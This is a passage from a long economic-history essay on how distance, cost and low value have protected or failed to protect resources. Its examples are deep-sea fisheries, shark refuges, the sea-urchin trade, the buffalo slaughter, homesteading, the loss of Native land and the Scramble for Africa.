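Fleets also moved into deeper water. Morato, Watson and colleagues (2006), in *Fishing down the deep*, found that over 50 years world landings of fish that live on or near the bottom had shifted towards deeper-water species. This method misses boats that follow the same species into deeper water. When Watson and Morato (2013), in *Fishing Down the Deep*, counted such moves as well, the trend was about five times as steep. By their estimate, the average depth of fishing increased by 62.5 metres a decade, or about 350 metres since 1950.

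Morato and colleagues called the deep sea the last refuge for commercial fish and warned against treating it as a replacement for shallower stocks. Deep-water fish generally live long, mature late and produce few young, so a depleted stock recovers slowly. Many of them also gather on seamounts (underwater mountains) to feed or spawn, so, like schooling anchovies, they stay easy to catch when few are left. Depth makes each day of trawling expensive, but once a crew can cover that expense, little else slows its fishing.

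The slender armorhead is a typical case. Fleets, mostly Soviet, found it on the seamounts north-west of Hawaii in 1969 and caught an estimated 150,000 tonnes the following year. Such seamount fisheries have usually lasted between a few years and two decades.

Bottom trawling below 400 metres has supplied less than 0.5% of the world's catch since 1950. The fleets could have left these fish alone with almost no loss to the world's food supply, but a captain decides where to fish by what his own trip will earn. Depth still keeps trawlers out below about 2,000 metres, where most of the ocean floor lies.

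### Where large predators survive

Fishermen prize sharks, marlin and other large predators, so a refuge from fishing should show most clearly in the numbers of these species. For *Remote reefs and seamounts are the last refuges for marine predators*, Letessier, Mouillot and colleagues (2019) made 1,041 recordings with baited cameras between April 2012 and January 2015, in nine regions from the Chagos Islands in the Indian Ocean to the South Pacific. Each rig drifted for two hours, 10 metres below the surface, with two cameras pointed at a canister of crushed sardines. For each species, the researchers noted the largest number of animals visible in a single frame, which avoids counting the same fish twice.

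They identified 23,200 animals of 109 species, including 841 sharks. Only 12% of the recordings showed a shark, and 13% showed no animals. The researchers then used a statistical model that can detect thresholds to explain the number of species, the size of the animals and the number of sharks. They tested natural conditions such as water temperature, depth and distance to the nearest seamount, along with several measures of human pressure. The most important of these was the distance to the nearest "market", meaning a capital, large city or port, which ranged from 11 to 1,450 km.

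Distance from a market had no effect on the number of species, but for sharks it accounted for 20% of the variation, more than any other factor. Sharks became more numerous, and animals larger, beyond about 1,250 km. Earlier research had found that 14 to 200 km was enough to shelter a large mass of fish. Letessier and colleagues think the growing range of fishing fleets helps explain why their figure is so much higher, and they expect the figure to rise further.

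There is little evidence for a threshold at exactly 1,250 km. No camera was more than 1,450 km from a market, and the refuges beyond the threshold were near two places, the Chagos Islands and Rapa Iti in French Polynesia. The researchers used the maximum length on record for each species instead of measuring the animals on film, so their size index shows which species were present, not whether individuals had lived long enough to grow large. Natural conditions explained about 80% of the variation in shark numbers, and the model predicted many sharks in some shallow waters close to ports, for example off northern Australia.

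Legal protection made no detectable difference. Letessier and colleagues placed 390 of their cameras in the Chagos reserve, which covers 640,000 square kilometres and bans all fishing, but found no more sharks than around other remote places such as Rapa Iti. The reserve was only two years old at the first visit and five at the second, and illegal fishing continued inside it. Fishing before and after the ban is thought to have cut its grey reef sharks by 21% and its silvertip sharks by 93%. Since every large no-take reserve in the study was also remote, they could not fully separate the effects of protection and distance. *Depth and benthic habitat influence shallow and mesophotic predatory fishes* reports plentiful large predators at Middleton Reef, off eastern Australia, but the two effects are hard to separate there too, because the reef is remote and fishing is now illegal.

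Governments have also tended to protect water that fishermen didn't much want. The large no-take reserves of the Indo-Pacific are disproportionately deep water. Letessier and colleagues predicted that the typical spot inside them has 44% as many sharks as the typical spot in unprotected sea and scores 6% as high on their rescaled index of body size. They describe Australia's marine parks as "residual" to commercial use because the parks cover places that nobody currently threatens.

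### Sea urchins, from Japan to Maine

Distance protects a fish stock only until a buyer finds it worth reaching. *Globalization, roving bandits, and marine resources* (Berkes, Hughes and colleagues, 2006) applies the economist Mancur Olson's term "roving bandits" to exploiters who move from one stock to the next faster than regulators can respond. These exploiters have no stake in the long-term health of any one place and so no reason to conserve it, as the University of Maine's *Report Examines Threat of “Roving Bandits” to Local Fisheries* explains. The result is serial depletion, by place as well as by species.

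The sea urchin trade is their best-known example. Japanese diners prize urchin roe, and Japan's stocks collapsed in the mid-1970s. *Competition, cooperation, and learning in the marine commons*, by Johnson, Wilson and colleagues, reproduces Berkes and colleagues' harvest record. Harvests rose next in Korea, then in Washington and Oregon, Baja California, California, Chile, Alaska and British Columbia, Russia, and lastly Maine and the neighbouring coast of Canada.

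Maine lobstermen considered the green sea urchin a pest. Fishing had removed most of the large fish that ate urchins, which then covered wide areas of the shallow seabed. They filled lobster traps and ate the bait, and lobstermen destroyed them on sight. Even in 1966, an unusually busy year, fishermen landed only 143,000 pounds, worth a little over $4,000, or about 3 cents a pound. *Over the Brink* (Hunter 2022) recounts that the yen strengthened against the dollar in the mid-to-late 1980s. Japanese buyers could then afford to have whole urchins flown from Maine, so distance was no longer a barrier.

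Divers and draggers landed 1.4 million pounds of urchins in 1987 and about 40 million pounds in 1993, the peak year. At first buyers were so selective that, by one estimate, they paid for only one urchin in ten. In 1989 processors developed a cheap product for Japanese supermarkets, which made even poor roe worth selling and extended the season from winter to the whole year. The average price rose from about 17 cents a pound in 1987 to more than a dollar in 1996.

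The harvest began near Portland, where the first buyers were, and moved east county by county as the western stocks were depleted. The fishermen whom Johnson and colleagues interviewed described the same pattern happening faster on individual rock ledges. Maine's fisheries department proposed restrictions in 1990 and 1992, but it had no stock assessment to justify them and the industry did not support them. The state closed the fishery to newcomers in 1994, when 2,725 people already held licences and the catch had passed its peak. In the 2021–22 season about 100 people landed 383 tonnes, roughly 2% of the peak.

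Divers' catches fell to between 125 and 150 pounds per hour on the bottom, which Hunter thinks was probably the point at which diving stopped paying. In Gordon's model, the stock should have settled there too. But in western Maine, catch rates climbed back to about 150 pounds an hour in the late 1990s while divers and buyers were still leaving, and Hunter concludes from the state's surveys that the rates had stopped tracking the stock. This was partly because the least successful divers were quitting, which raised the average. Divers could also keep their catches up by moving to ledges that others had not yet cleared. Each ledge had its own break-even stock, but the coast as a whole did not have one until divers ran out of fresh ledges.

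Urchins have not recovered along much of the coast, even where the harvest has ended. Their abundance had depended on keeping the seabed bare. Once they were gone, kelp and other seaweeds grew back, and these shelter large crabs that eat young urchins.

Distance has been even less of an obstacle to the trade in sea cucumbers, which keep well because merchants dry them before shipping. Between 1996 and 2011, the number of countries supplying Hong Kong, the main gateway to Chinese consumers, rose from 35 to 83. *Contagious exploitation of marine resources* reports that these countries hold more than 90% of the world's tropical coastline, and that distance from Hong Kong could not explain where new fisheries appeared. This is consistent with the camera survey, because Letessier and colleagues measured distance to the nearest city or port of any kind rather than to Hong Kong. Distance from China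 gives little protection to a reef close to an airport.

### Subsidies for distance

Fishing far from home takes more fuel and crew time, and governments pay much of the cost. Tickler and colleagues found that the farther a country's fleet fishes from home, the more its government tends to spend on fuel, vessels and other support. In Taiwan these subsidies came to more than 80% of the value of the industrial catch. At a rate of 80%, if all the money goes towards fishing costs, an owner who lands $1,000 worth of fish can spend $1,800 catching them without losing money. The ship can then break even on a stock about 44% smaller than it would need without the subsidy, if catches fall in proportion to the stock.

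In 2018, Enric Sala and colleagues studied the economics of fishing on the high seas, the waters beyond any country's control. According to Tickler and colleagues' summary, the main countries with distant-water fleets would earn much less there without subsidies, and some of their profits would disappear. At least part of the high seas is therefore a refuge that fleets enter at a loss to their own countries, much as Soviet whalers kept killing whales to meet state targets. When the Soviet Union collapsed and its support for distant fishing ended, the successor states' fleets cut back in the south-west Atlantic and concentrated on waters nearer home.

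Owners have found other ways to avoid some of the cost of fishing far from port. Refrigerated cargo ships collect the catch at sea and deliver supplies, so fishing boats don't have to make the long trip back. Some owners save on wages and working conditions, which Tickler and colleagues think may contribute to the growing number of human rights abuses on fishing vessels. Others fish illegally or register their ships in countries with lax rules.

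### When rarity raises the price

Subsidies lower the cost of catching the last fish, and scarcity can raise their value. In 2006 Franck Courchamp and colleagues named this effect of scarcity the anthropogenic Allee effect. An ordinary Allee effect occurs when animals become so sparse that they breed or survive less well, for example because they cannot find mates. In the anthropogenic version, people pay more for a species because it is rare, so hunters pursue it harder as it declines.

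How much of a remnant this destroys depends on how fast the price rises relative to the cost of finding the animals. In the first section's whale example, whaling stopped at 25,000 animals when the price was fixed and never stopped when the price doubled with each halving of the stock. If the price rises by 41% with each halving, whaling stops at 6,250 animals, so even a moderate premium for rarity removes three-quarters of the remnant.

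Taylor and Weder use the shark-fin trade as their example of a continuing slaughter driven by demand. Fast economic growth and more open trade in Asia raised incomes, so many more people could afford shark-fin soup. This differs from Courchamp's mechanism because richer diners would have bought more fins even if sharks had stayed common, but both raise the price. Taylor and Weder also find that CITES, the international convention on trade in endangered species, acted long after the danger was clear from population data, and that its measures for sharks are weak and leave out many threatened species.

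Demand for a luxury can also fall for reasons unrelated to the animal. Eriksson and Clarke (2015), in *Chinese market responses to overexploitation of sharks and sea cucumbers*, think that a government-led backlash against conspicuous consumption in China, together with pressure from conservationists, had some effect on the volume of shark fins traded. Sea cucumbers received much less attention, although seven species are endangered.

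### Enclosing the sea

Britain and Iceland clashed repeatedly over fishing in the Cod Wars between 1958 and 1976, and Iceland finally expelled the British trawlers. Other coastal countries were also claiming wider waters by then. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, formalised these claims by giving each coastal country control over fishing within 200 nautical miles (370 km) of its shore. Most fish come from the shallow waters of the continental shelves, so the new zones took in most of the world's fishing.

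The first effect was on who fished where. Japan began to shrink its distant-water fleet in the mid-1970s, partly because other countries closed their waters and partly because of rising wages and cheaper competitors. The smaller fleet has been relatively profitable, as Gordon's theory would predict when some ships leave. But many excluded fleets soon negotiated their way back, especially into the waters of developing countries. Between 1950 and 2014, the share of the catch that the 20 largest fishing countries took on the high seas or in foreign zones rose from 16% to 23%. *Fish grabbing* identifies productive waters under weak governments as the targets. Other fleets went farther out, and *Marine foods sourced from farther* attributes some of the growth in fishing distance to the new controls.

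The effect on fish stocks depended on how the coastal country used its new power. A country that expels foreign boats can still let its own boats race one another. Canada extended its control to 200 miles in 1977, then built up its own fleet, and had to close the cod fishery off Newfoundland in 1992 after the stock collapsed. Maine had full authority over its urchins, which all lived in state waters, yet Johnson and colleagues conclude that each ledge remained open access, since any diver licensed for the zone could clear it. The world's industrial catch per square kilometre of fished ocean has dropped by 22% since 1996, when the zones were already well established. It might have dropped further without them, but catch figures alone are not enough to tell.

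More than half of the ocean lies outside the 200-mile zones, and two recent agreements apply to it. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies, adopted in 2022, took effect in September 2025. It prohibits subsidies for illegal fishing and for fishing on parts of the high seas that no regional body regulates, and it restricts subsidies for fishing overfished stocks. It does not generally prohibit the fuel and shipbuilding subsidies that allow fleets to reach distant waters, an issue members left for later negotiations.

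The High Seas Treaty, adopted in 2023, took effect in January 2026. It allows member countries to create protected areas on the high seas, by vote if they cannot reach consensus. It sets no catch limits and leaves the existing regional bodies in charge of fishing. Each country remains responsible for policing the ships that fly its flag, so a high-seas reserve could have the same trouble with illegal fishing as the reserve around the Chagos Islands.

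## The American frontier: buffalo, land claims and Indian reservations

Unlike coastal countries, which enclosed their fishing grounds by proclamation, the United States enclosed the West by letting its citizens race for it, first for the animals and then for the land. The races left a few small herds of buffalo, hundreds of millions of acres of desert and mountain that no settler had claimed, and the reservations, where Native nations kept a small part of their former territory.

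### The buffalo

*Buffalo Hunt* (Taylor 2011) puts the number of buffalo in North America in the sixteenth century at 25 to 30 million. Settlers took more than a century to clear buffalo from the land east of the Mississippi, by farming their range and shooting them for food. On the Great Plains, 10 to 15 million were still alive around 1865, but fewer than 100 wild ones remained in the late 1880s.

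The plains herds had lasted because a dead buffalo was worth little. Railway cars had no refrigeration, so merchants could sell the meat only salted, cured or smoked. Native hunters traded buffalo robes, which were winter coats tanned with the hair on, but robes came only from animals killed in the three coldest months, and the southern herd's coats were rarely good enough. Nobody knew how to make the hides into leather cheaply. William Hornaday, the Smithsonian taxidermist who wrote the classic history of the slaughter in 1889, thought that people killed fewer than 500,000 buffalo a year before 1870. Taylor calculates that the herds could have withstood more. If the plains could feed K = 15 million buffalo and the growth rate r was 0.2 a year, a herd of S = 7.5 million would produce a yearly surplus of rS(1 − S/K) = 750,000.

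Distance no longer protected the herds by the time the slaughter began. The Union Pacific railway reached Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 1867, and the Kansas Pacific reached Denver in 1870. For several years, hunters could have shipped hides east from the middle of the buffalo range, but they had no buyers.

In late 1870 or early 1871, tanners in England and Germany learned to turn buffalo hides into tough leather for boot soles and machine belts. New York dealers had first tried leading American tanners, who could not soften the hides. The dealers then sent several bales to England and promptly received an order for 10,000 more hides. The news reached the plains by word of mouth. In May 1871 a meat hunter named George Brown complained at a Kansas fort that his meat was spoiling in the heat. Other hunters told him to take the hides instead. He did not know what to do with hides, so they gave him the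 name of a dealer who would pay for them by cheque.

The price hunters got for a hide rose from nothing to about $2.80. A typical crew had a shooter, two skinners and a cook. If the shooter killed 60 buffalo a day, the crew took in about $4,500 a month. The four men could have earned perhaps $200 a month between them in other work.

Taylor's model resembles Gordon's, except that hunters differ in skill. The smallest herd worth hunting is w/(pα), where w is the wage in other work, p is the price of a hide and α is the skill of the best hunter. When p jumps, that minimum drops and less skilled hunters join. As the herd shrinks they leave, the least skilled first, so the number of hunters booms and then collapses.

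Based on the crew's earnings, we would expect many more buffalo to have survived than did. If kills had fallen in proportion to the herd, a crew making 22 times its wages would have earned no more than those wages once about a twenty-second of the herd was left, or roughly half a million animals. It would have stopped sooner if it also had to pay for wagons and ammunition. Kills probably did not fall in proportion, because buffalo bunch together and two good skinners could strip only about 60 a day. A crew that found a thousand animals could therefore do as well for two weeks as one that found a hundred thousand. Sinn's exception for schooling anchovies probably applied to buffalo too.

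The price did not slow the hunting either. Buffalo leather was a close substitute for cattle leather, and even in 1875, the peak year, buffalo hides made up only 3 or 4% of the world's hide exports, so the flood of hides did not push the price down enough to send hunters home. A hide sold for about $3.90 in 1871 and $3.40 in 1881. The steady price also meant that the last herds never became valuable enough for ranchers or legislators to hurry to save them.

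No one counted the buffalo that hunters killed. In the mid-1870s Colonel Richard Dodge asked the three main railways in buffalo country for their shipping figures, and only one replied. Taylor therefore estimated the kill from trade statistics, which record hide exports but do not separate buffalo from cattle. He converted the value of American hide exports into numbers of hides and estimated the cattle hides among them by assuming that exports contained no buffalo hides in 1870 or 1886. The remainder was almost six million buffalo hides, five million of them from the southern herd. Allowing for animals that hunters wounded or skinned badly, he estimated that nearly nine million buffalo died.

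As a check, Taylor compared Britain and France, whose tanners could use buffalo hides, with Canada, whose tanners apparently could not. The American share of British and French raw hide imports rose by nearly five percentage points between 1872 and 1879, from a base of about half a percent. Canada had no such surge. When hunters were later killing the northern herd, the rise was only about one point and not statistically significant. Taylor calls his case "largely circumstantial".

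Buffalo could also disappear without hide hunters. In Canada, the Métis (people of mixed Native and European descent) and Native hunters sold robes to traders and sold pemmican (dried meat mixed with fat and fruit) to the Hudson's Bay Company. The large Métis hunts began in the 1820s, and by 1879 the relatively small Canadian herd was gone. The low price per animal delayed the herd's destruction by several decades but did not prevent it.

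The herds in the United States stayed open access because the government did not restrict buffalo hunting, although it already limited the seal hunt on Alaska's Pribilof Islands to 100,000 animals a year. In 1874 both houses of Congress passed a bill to restrict buffalo hunting, but President Grant never signed it and it did not become law. His interior secretary, Columbus Delano, had written the year before that he would "not seriously regret the total disappearance of the buffalo", because it would force the Plains nations to depend on farming. Taylor cannot tell whether politics or ignorance explains the inaction. The break-even model leaves out the motive of officials who welcomed the slaughter because they saw the herds as valuable mainly to an enemy.

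The northern herd outlasted the southern one because the Sioux made hide hunting in Montana extremely dangerous until the army defeated them. Hunters wiped out the southern herd in 1879 and moved north once the danger had passed. The Northern Pacific railway reached Miles City in 1881, and by 1883 the commercial hunt there was failing.

Hornaday went to Montana in 1886 to collect buffalo specimens for the Smithsonian, and needed two expeditions and four months to find enough animals. Ranchers such as Charles Goodnight of Texas had started five captive herds from survivors, and almost all of today's buffalo descend from those herds. According to Taylor, these owners probably kept the species alive until federal protection arrived in the mid-1890s.

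### Racing for farmland

A hunter owned a buffalo as soon as he had shot and skinned it. Under the Homestead Act of 1862, a settler could claim 160 acres for free, but he received full title only after living there for five years, building a house and farm buildings, and improving the land. A settler who did not want to wait could buy land from the government at $1.25 an acre. Homesteaders obtained 270 million acres in all (Allen and Leonard 2024, *Late Homesteading*).

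The most famous claim race was the Oklahoma land run of 22 April 1889, when the government opened nearly two million acres in the middle of Indian Territory, which the Creek and Seminole nations had ceded after the Civil War. About 50,000 people waited at the boundary for the noon signal, though the area had room for only about 12,000 farms of 160 acres. Others, called "sooners", had slipped in early to hide near the best plots, and lawsuits over their claims went on for years.

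Ordinary homesteading was a slower race, and it brought people to the land before farming there was profitable. Suppose a plot is so far from a railway that a farmer would lose $100 on it this year. As towns and railways approach, the annual return improves by $10 each year, so the farm breaks even in year ten and earns more every year after that. An owner who could leave the plot empty would start farming in year ten. At 10% interest, the plot is worth about $424 to that owner today.

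Under the Homestead Act, nobody owns the plot until someone lives on it. If one family plans to arrive in year ten, another can take the plot by arriving in year nine and accepting a $10 loss, and a third can come in year eight. Even arriving in year five would leave a claim worth about $340 today, so families would arrive even earlier. The race ends with a family that moves in now. Its losses over the first ten years have a present value of $424, exactly as much as the later profits, so farming at a loss uses up all the future rent of the plot.

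*The Race for Property Rights* (Anderson and Hill, 1990) is the usual reference for this argument. Whitney's course notes, *Economics 357*, quote the conclusion that the Homestead Act destroyed much of the value of the country's land because settlers used up that value by farming too early. Some rent survives because some settlers lose less than others by farming early. A family that would lose $60 on a plot when its rivals would lose $100 keeps part of the $40 difference.

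A fishing ground that cannot cover a boat's costs this year is safe from fishing this year. Frontier farmland could be claimed even while it was unprofitable, because a claimant who accepted early losses got the title and all the later profits. Plots were safe only if they looked permanently unprofitable or if their profits were too far off to be worth the wait.

Douglas Allen answered in a 1991 article subtitled "How the West Was Really Won". He agreed that homesteading made people settle too early but thought this was its purpose. The Confederacy, foreign powers and Native nations all had claims or forces in the West, and an empty territory is hard to defend. Settlers who had to live on their land held it for the United States and cost the Treasury much less than an army would have. On this view, the settlers' early losses secured the government's title.

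The two accounts are compatible. A settler who farmed for ten years at a loss used up the plot's rent, regardless of what the government gained. Allen's argument explains why a government might choose this wasteful method over selling the land to people willing to wait. On his account, homesteading was also a pre-emptive claim, paid for by the settlers who made it.

### Land that nobody claimed

The government surveyed land, usually offered it at auction, and then opened what remained to both homesteaders and cash buyers. Allen and Leonard sort the results by the land's value to a private claimant. Buyers and homesteaders both raced for land worth more than the cash price of $1.25 an acre. Only homesteaders wanted land worth between zero and $1.25, since a buyer would have paid more than it was worth. Land with a negative value, which would cost more to settle than it would ever return even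 if it were free, went unclaimed and stayed in federal ownership.

This leftover land shrank for decades after settlers had taken the best farmland. Of the 1.27 million homesteads in 16 western states, 63% date from after 1895, including 131,000 of the 139,000 in Montana. Congress had by then begun to offer larger plots for drier country. A 1909 act doubled the limit to 320 acres where irrigation was not feasible, and a 1916 act allowed still larger plots for raising livestock. Irrigation projects and dry-farming methods also made marginal land seem worth trying. The race ended in 1934, when the Taylor Grazing Act put the remaining open range under federal management, although homesteading stayed legal until 1976.

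The federal government still owns more than 640 million acres, nearly 30% of the country's land, according to Farrell, Burow and colleagues in *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples*. Settlers at first saw most of this as empty land of little value, and several early national parks exist partly because no one wanted to farm them. But the government also held back land that people did want. It had withdrawn 40 million acres from settlement by 1897, and Theodore Roosevelt withdrew another 234 million. In 1910 Congress also closed land with coal, oil, gas or phosphate to settlers. Some of the withdrawn acres later reopened, and the present total includes Alaska, so it is hard to tell exactly how much of today's federal land was unwanted and how much was withheld.

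Low farming value kept this federal land out of private ownership much more reliably than it kept people from using it. Ranchers grazed cattle and sheep on the unclaimed range for decades without owning it or paying to use it. The grass was open to anyone even though no one thought the soil worth having, and overgrazing was one reason for the 1934 act. The government has since leased large areas of the land for grazing, drilling and mining.

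### The Black Hills, 1868 to 1877

Native nations had lived on all of this land before the settlers came. Before about 1870 the United States lacked the power to confiscate the Great Plains, so it made treaties under which several nations kept very large territories in exchange for safe passage, forts and land for settlers. The treaties became harsher as the army grew stronger. In a 2012 text analysis of about six hundred treaties, cited by Allen and Leonard, Spirling attributes this change to rising American power. Congress ended treaty-making with Native nations in 1871.

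The 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie set aside the Great Sioux Reservation in what is now western South Dakota, including the Black Hills. The government promised to keep outsiders off it, and any later sale needed the signatures of three-quarters of the adult Sioux men. Few white Americans had any use for the Black Hills at the time. In 1874 an army expedition under George Custer reported gold there, and prospectors rushed in. The army turned some of them back at first, then stopped trying.

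In 1875 the government offered to buy the hills, and the Sioux refused. It then ordered the bands living off the reservation to report to government agencies, and went to war with those that did not. The Sioux and Cheyenne destroyed Custer's command at the Little Bighorn in June 1876. Two months later Congress cut off food rations to the Sioux until they gave up the hills. With the buffalo disappearing, many had little else to eat. Commissioners collected signatures from only about a tenth of the men, and in February 1877 Congress took the land anyway. Allen and Leonard, drawing on the historian Colin Calloway, write that Sioux land shrank from 134 million acres to 15 million that year, when the Sioux lost their rights outside the reservation.

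The treaty had lasted six years before the gold reports and lasted less than three years after them. Its wording did not change during that time, but the land became more valuable and the army grew stronger relative to the Sioux. It is hard to say how long the Sioux would have kept the Black Hills without the gold, since the government also took plenty of land that had none.

### Allotment

After the wars, the government turned to land inside the reservations. Under the General Allotment Act of 1887, also called the Dawes Act, officials could divide a reservation into individual plots of 80 to 320 acres, whether or not the tribe agreed. They gave every member a plot, declared the rest "surplus" and opened it to outsiders. Supporters said private plots would turn Native Americans into farmers. Reservation farming had already been growing rapidly, according to nativeland.info's *The General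 Allotment Act of 1887 Crippled Native Agriculture for Generations*, which relies on the economist Leonard Carlson.

The government kept each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner could not sell it. Officials could end the trust early by declaring the owner "competent". From 1906 they did this on a large scale, and many of these owners soon sold to whites. By the estimates Allen and Leonard give, the tribes lost between 90 and 100 million acres, about two-thirds of their land, through these sales and the loss of surplus land. That would have left about 45 to 50 million acres when Congress ended allotment in 1934. The government had divided only about half of the western reservations by then.

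Tribes went to court from the start. In the early 1890s a federal commission pressed the Kiowa to accept allotment and sell their surplus land. The commissioners replaced the version that some of the Kiowa had signed with one that had forged signatures. Even with the forgeries, it was between 21 and 91 signatures short of what the treaty required. The Kiowa chief Lone Wolf sued with help from the Indian Rights Association, a reform group that was confident of winning. In 1903 the Supreme Court ruled against him, holding that Congress could override a treaty and that the court would not examine Congress's reasons.

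Allen and Leonard use such disputes to explain why homesteading outlived the open frontier. By 1890 no rival army threatened the West, but tribes might still win back land in court. Homesteaders had to live on their claims, and judges were unlikely to evict thousands of families. If the government lost a case, it would pay for the land and keep it. Doubts about title also lowered land prices and kept buyers away, which left the land to homesteaders. In Montana, 84% of the land that officials opened under the 1909 act had come from tribes through what Allen and Leonard class as a taking, such as acquisition without a ratified treaty or payment. The act was meant for dry country, so climate may explain part of this overlap.

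### Oil under the Osage reservation

The Osage moved from Kansas to Indian Territory in the early 1870s and bought nearly 1.5 million acres from the Cherokee. Some Osage leaders wanted the land because it was hilly and rocky, and they expected white farmers to leave them alone there. In 1897 drillers found oil under it.

The Osage held out against allotment until 1906. By then they knew their land held oil, and they bargained for better terms than most tribes got. The law divided the surface among 2,229 members, left no surplus for settlers, and kept the oil and gas as the tribe's joint property. Each member received an equal share of the royalties, which by the early 1920s had made the Osage one of the richest peoples in the world.

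The wealth attracted people who wanted to take it. Congress required many Osage to have guardians, usually local white men, who controlled their spending and often stole from them. Outsiders could inherit royalty shares, so some married into Osage families and killed their new relatives. At least two dozen Osage died in suspicious circumstances in the 1920s. Congress then restricted who could inherit the shares.

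Yet the Osage still own their minerals, while the Sioux lost the Black Hills outright. This is partly because the government was no longer at war with the tribes in 1906. The Osage had also bought their land and held a deed to it. And oil companies did not need to own the reservation to profit from it. They could lease the right to drill and pay a royalty, which was cheaper than fighting over title, whereas the Black Hills prospectors and the townspeople who followed them wanted the land itself.

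### How much was left, and how good it was

In a 2021 study in *Science*, Farrell and colleagues made the first attempt to measure land loss for nearly all tribes in the contiguous United States. They used treaties, court records, tribal archives and government maps to list the counties where each tribe had once lived, then compared that list with the land tribes hold today.

| | Finding |
|---|---|
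| Area with at least one tribe present | 93.9% smaller than in the historical period |
| Area when each tribe's land counts separately | 98.9% smaller |
| Tribes with no recognised land today | 42.1% |
| Land of the other tribes, as a share of their former area | 2.6% on average; median 0.4% |
| Distance from former to present land | 239 km on average; median 131 km |

The method treats a tribe as present throughout a county if the tribe held land anywhere in that county, which overstates its former area, while gaps in the records understate it. The present-day total of 426,598 square kilometres, or about 105 million acres, is on the high side because it includes statistical areas in Oklahoma where non-Natives own much of the land. The federal government holds about 56 million acres of reservation land in trust, according to the UCLA Anderson Review.

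The land that the tribes kept has nearly two more days a year above 38°C than the land they lost and 23% less rain, though it does slightly better on average on a long-term drought index. It is 19% less likely to lie over the kinds of rock basins that contain oil and gas. But its soil holds about as much carbon, and it is lower and 29% less rugged, which makes it easier to plough. Farrell and colleagues warn that the former territories were so large that they naturally included more mountains.

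These averages fit the idea that the government moved tribes to land that settlers did not want. Nearly half of the tribes also ended up closer to federal land, much of it left unclaimed after the homestead era. But the differences in quality are modest next to the difference in area, as for a tribe whose land is slightly drier but 97% smaller. Settlers took both good and middling land.

Not all reservations were poor in natural resources, and a Hoover Institution article disputes the common view that they are. Leonard, Parker and Anderson (2017) combined data on rainfall, soil quality and income, and found that between 1970 and 2010 reservations with little prime farmland had higher incomes than those with more of it. Across American counties, by contrast, better land goes with higher incomes. They published a later version in 2019 as *Land quality, land rights, and indigenous poverty*.

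In *Poverty from Incomplete Property Rights*, Leonard, Parker and Anderson attribute the pattern to how the government carried out allotment. After 1934, plots still in trust stayed in trust. When an owner died, the plot usually passed to all the heirs together, so one field might end up with dozens of owners who could not easily agree on how to use it. Banks would not accept trust land as security for a loan, and a federal agency had to approve most decisions about it. They therefore argue that poor soil alone does not fully explain reservation poverty.

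### What title and courts preserved

The restrictions that made trust land hard to use also kept it from being sold. Allottees with full title could sell, and a great many did, some because they couldn't pay the taxes that came with ownership. The UCLA Anderson Review reports an estimate that full property rights would add $4,000 to $15,000 to the value of an acre near reservations today. The restrictions cost owners a lot, but much of the trust land would probably have left Native hands if its owners had been free to sell it in the 1920s.

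Courts protected some uses of land and water that Congress had not clearly taken away. In 1905 the Supreme Court upheld the right of the Yakama, in Washington State, to keep fishing at their old sites outside the reservation, even where the riverbank was private property. Three years later it ruled that although the agreement creating the Fort Belknap reservation in Montana did not mention water, the reservation came with the right to enough water to farm it, which can be worth more than the land in dry country.

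Tribes rarely got their land back. The Indian Claims Commission, which Congress set up in 1946, could award only money. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the United States owed the Sioux compensation for the Black Hills, and upheld an award of $17.1 million plus interest from 1877, a total of more than $100 million. The Sioux refused the money because they want the hills. It has stayed in a government account, where interest has raised it above $1 billion.

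Courts have also had to decide whether a reservation still exists after settlers have moved in. In *Solem v. Bartlett* (1984), the Supreme Court recognised that a reservation might shrink in practice where settlers had flooded the part opened to settlement and it had "long since lost its Indian character". Allen and Leonard list eight such cases between 1962 and 2016, and the tribes' boundaries survived in four of them, including *Solem*. In 2020, the court held that Congress had never abolished the Creek reservation in eastern Oklahoma, which contains most of Tulsa. The ruling changed which courts could try crimes there, but no homeowner had to give back any land.

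## The Scramble for Africa and the territories nobody took

European governments claimed vast areas of Africa that few Europeans had seen and hardly any wanted to live in, whereas American settlers wanted much of the land that their government took from Native nations. By the usual estimate, Europeans ruled about 10% of Africa in 1870, mostly in the far north and south and at coastal trading posts, and about 90% by 1914, when only Ethiopia and Liberia were independent.

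Europeans had traded on the African coast for four centuries without taking much of the interior. Malaria killed a large share of those who went inland, and African states controlled the trade routes and could usually defeat the small forces that came. After 1850, quinine cut the deaths from malaria, steamers opened the rivers, and quick-firing rifles made small armies much more dangerous. Conquest became easier, much as catching rorquals did after Foyn's cannon. But governments also took a good deal of land that still could not raise enough revenue to cover its own administration.

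### The Berlin Conference

German chancellor Otto von Bismarck invited the other powers to Berlin in November 1884 to settle disputes over trade on the Congo and Niger rivers. Fourteen governments, including those of the United States and the Ottoman Empire, signed the *General Act of the Conference at Berlin* in February 1885. No African society had a delegate there, as *Berlin Conference* notes.

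The delegates to the Berlin Conference declared free trade in the Congo basin and agreed on rules for new claims, but they did not divide Africa on a map, although people often say they did. A government that took new land on the coast had to notify the others so that they could object. Article 35, reproduced in Afrolegends' *The Berlin Conference 1884* (2017), also required it to establish enough authority there to protect existing rights and, where the powers had agreed on it, freedom of trade. Lawyers call this the principle of effective occupation. According to the German Federal Foreign Office's account of the conference, raising a flag was no longer enough to claim land.

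Article 35 applies the rule only to regions "on the coasts of the African Continent", although that account describes it as covering the whole of a claimed territory. Europeans had already claimed most of the coast. Lumen Learning's *The General Act of the Conference* notes that governments later claimed many inland territories without showing that they occupied them. Germany, which had only just begun to acquire African colonies, had wanted a stricter rule.

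A government could gain a right to inland territory with little effort. It could sign treaties with local rulers, who often did not know what the European text said, or agree on a boundary with the one rival that might object. It could also rely on the doctrine of hinterland, which gave the owner of a coast a claim to the land behind it.

### Claiming land to keep a rival out

Suppose a stretch of savanna would bring in £10,000 a year in customs duties and cost £50,000 a year to garrison. Britain would normally leave it alone. But if France took it, French tariffs would shut out British merchants and Britain would need more troops on the nearest frontier, at a total cost of £60,000 a year. Britain would therefore do better to take the land and lose £40,000 a year. If France would lose as much from a British claim, it has the same reason to move first. Whichever country takes the land, the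 two together lose £100,000 a year, whereas they would lose nothing if both stayed out.

Homesteaders farmed at a loss for the sake of later profits, but a government that fears a rival may have good reason to claim land pre-emptively, even if it will never be profitable. Low value protects land from such a government only if the land would also be of little use to the rival.

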